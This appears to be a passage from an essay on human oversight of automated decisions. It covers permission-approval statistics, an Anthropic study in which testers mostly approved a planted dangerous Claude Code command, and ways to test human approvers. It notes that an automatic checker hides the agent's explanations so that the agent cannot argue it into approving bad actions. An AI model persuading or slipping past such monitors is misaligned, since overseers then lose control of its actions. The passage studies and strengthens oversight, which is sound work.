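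An approval rate is informative once the share of bad requests is known. If 50 of those 1,000 requests had been bad, a user who refused only 30 must have approved at least 20 bad ones. A very high approval rate is therefore strong evidence that the user has not understood the requests when bad ones are common, but almost no evidence when they are rare. A low rate does not prove understanding either, as the example of the coin-tossing manager showed.

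Comparisons are more informative than a single rate. Anthropic reports that the same kind of user rejects 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. So people are willing to refuse an agent, and they may read a plan more carefully than a command that comes after dozens of others. But rejecting a plan is also a common way to ask for a better one, and plans may have more problems than commands do.

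The rate also leaves out actions taken without anyone answering a permission request. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips these requests, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about a fifth of their sessions. The statistics may therefore leave out the users who care least about the requests.

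Testing whether people catch bad requests requires a request already known to be bad. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checking program blocked 89% of the same commands.

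If the testers approved harmless commands as often as ordinary users approve commands in general, their review did little to screen out dangerous ones. If 5% of the commands were dangerous, about 4.5% of those they approved would be dangerous.

Anthropic published these results to support making the automatic check the default, and there is reason to expect real users to do better than the testers. The testers were working in a test environment, where a deleted database would not have harmed them. An engineer guarding her own company's data has more reason to look, but she also has a deadline, and her fiftieth request of the day looks much like the testers' fiftieth. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions personally when the stakes are high.

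The automatic check's designers remove everything the agent has written to explain or justify its actions, so the checking program sees only the user's messages and the actions themselves. They do this so that the agent can't argue the program into a bad decision. In their tests, the program did worse when it could read the agent's words.

### Tests for an approver

A utility that wanted to test its managers could choose among several methods, which reveal different things.

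| Test | What it can detect | How someone could pass without that |
|---|---|---|
| Rating one's own understanding | A feeling of understanding | By being confident |
| Explaining the action in one's own words | Knowledge-why, and some understanding-why if the explanation has to go step by step | By rewording a sentence, or asking a chatbot to write one |
| Teach-back | Knowledge-that and knowledge-why, as far as somebody passed them on | By rewording what one has just heard |
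| Predicting a changed case | Understanding-why | By memorising the limit, or guessing |
| Planted bad requests | Whether the person refuses bad requests | By following a reliable signal, or refusing everything |

Approvers' ratings of their own understanding are misleading when an explanation comes with the request. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people deciding whether to accept a wrong answer were more confident in their decision if they had seen an explanation (5.5 on a scale of 7, compared with 4.9). Palod and colleagues asked participants after each problem whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Half of the answers were wrong, but when participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time. Their judgements were right 56% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 67% of the time when they found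 it unhelpful.

Having a manager explain the closure before she rates her own understanding would make the rating more accurate, as it did for Rozenblit and Keil's participants. Her explanation is also a rough test of whether she has understood. Idris can write that the other pipe is big enough, and someone marking his answer might not notice that he has only reworded the system's sentence. A manager who understands but explains badly, such as the one who once spent a night with a sick baby and no water, can also fail the test.

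*Teach-back* comes from medicine. A nurse explains how to take a drug, asks the patient to say in his own words what he is going to do, and explains again if he gets it wrong. The method is good at finding misunderstandings of the words. If Vincent's doctor had used it, he would have described a thin needle, and she could have corrected him before she picked up the gun needle. If Tomas had asked Petra to repeat why closing the valve slowly was safe, she might have said that demand would rise only a little, and he would have known that she had misunderstood "surge". But teach-back checks an answer only against what the speaker said, so a manager can pass after hearing a false demand figure from a contractor.

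Asking about a changed case comes closest to testing the abilities on Hills's list. The utility could show a manager tonight's request and ask whether the closure would still be safe if demand were 104. This resembles Lumbroso's test, except that the manager predicts what would happen to the water rather than what the planning system would choose. Idris would have to guess, so he would have a one in two chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and a one in 256 chance of answering all eight correctly if the utility asked eight.

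Some of the changes in the questions should leave the closure safe, or a manager could pass by always answering "unsafe". Some questions should also change demand and pipe B's capacity together, because a manager could answer questions that change only one thing by memorising the limits. Whoever writes the answers needs to work from the full figures. A tester who believed that demand was a steady 80 would make the same mistake as Petra and mark her limit of 25% as correct.

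Even a well-designed question helps the manager by drawing her attention to demand, whereas in the heat wave she had to connect a forecast with a request that didn't mention the weather. The utility could test whether she makes that connection unprompted by sending her a planted bad request, one that looks ordinary but is unsafe given that day's forecast, and seeing whether she refuses it.

Planted requests test what the residents care about, which is whether the manager stops harmful requests. Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a manager who reliably refuses bad requests has done her job, whether or not she understands them. Nora would pass on ordinary nights by following the green light. A manager who refused everything would pass too, so the utility has to check how she treats good requests. It should also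 plant the requests during ordinary shifts, because a manager who catches a bad request on a training day may miss the same one at four in the morning, as the testers did after their fiftieth request.

The main difficulty is the number of bad requests the utility would have to plant. If Petra catches all 10 that it plants, her true rate of approving bad requests could still be as high as 26%, because someone who missed a quarter of them would have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching ten in a row. Where each bad closure could kill somebody, the utility needed that rate to be below about 1.7%. To be equally sure of that, it would have to plant about 175 requests and see her catch every one, though she gets only 200 real requests a year. It could plant the same few requests with many managers and learn how they do on average, but not which of them was weak.

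Planting bad requests also changes what it measures, because managers who expect a trap once a week will read more carefully. That is good for the district as long as the traps continue. A tester can also only plant the kinds of bad request he has thought of. If all his plants have demand figures that are too high, a manager may learn to check demand and never ask how fast the contractor means to close the valve.

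When a manager refuses a planted request, the utility can learn more by asking her what would have to be different for her to approve it. Suppose she refuses one on a night when demand is 104. She may have seen the problem, reacted to a red light, or been in a bad mood. Her answer will show whether she based her refusal on the water or only on the light.
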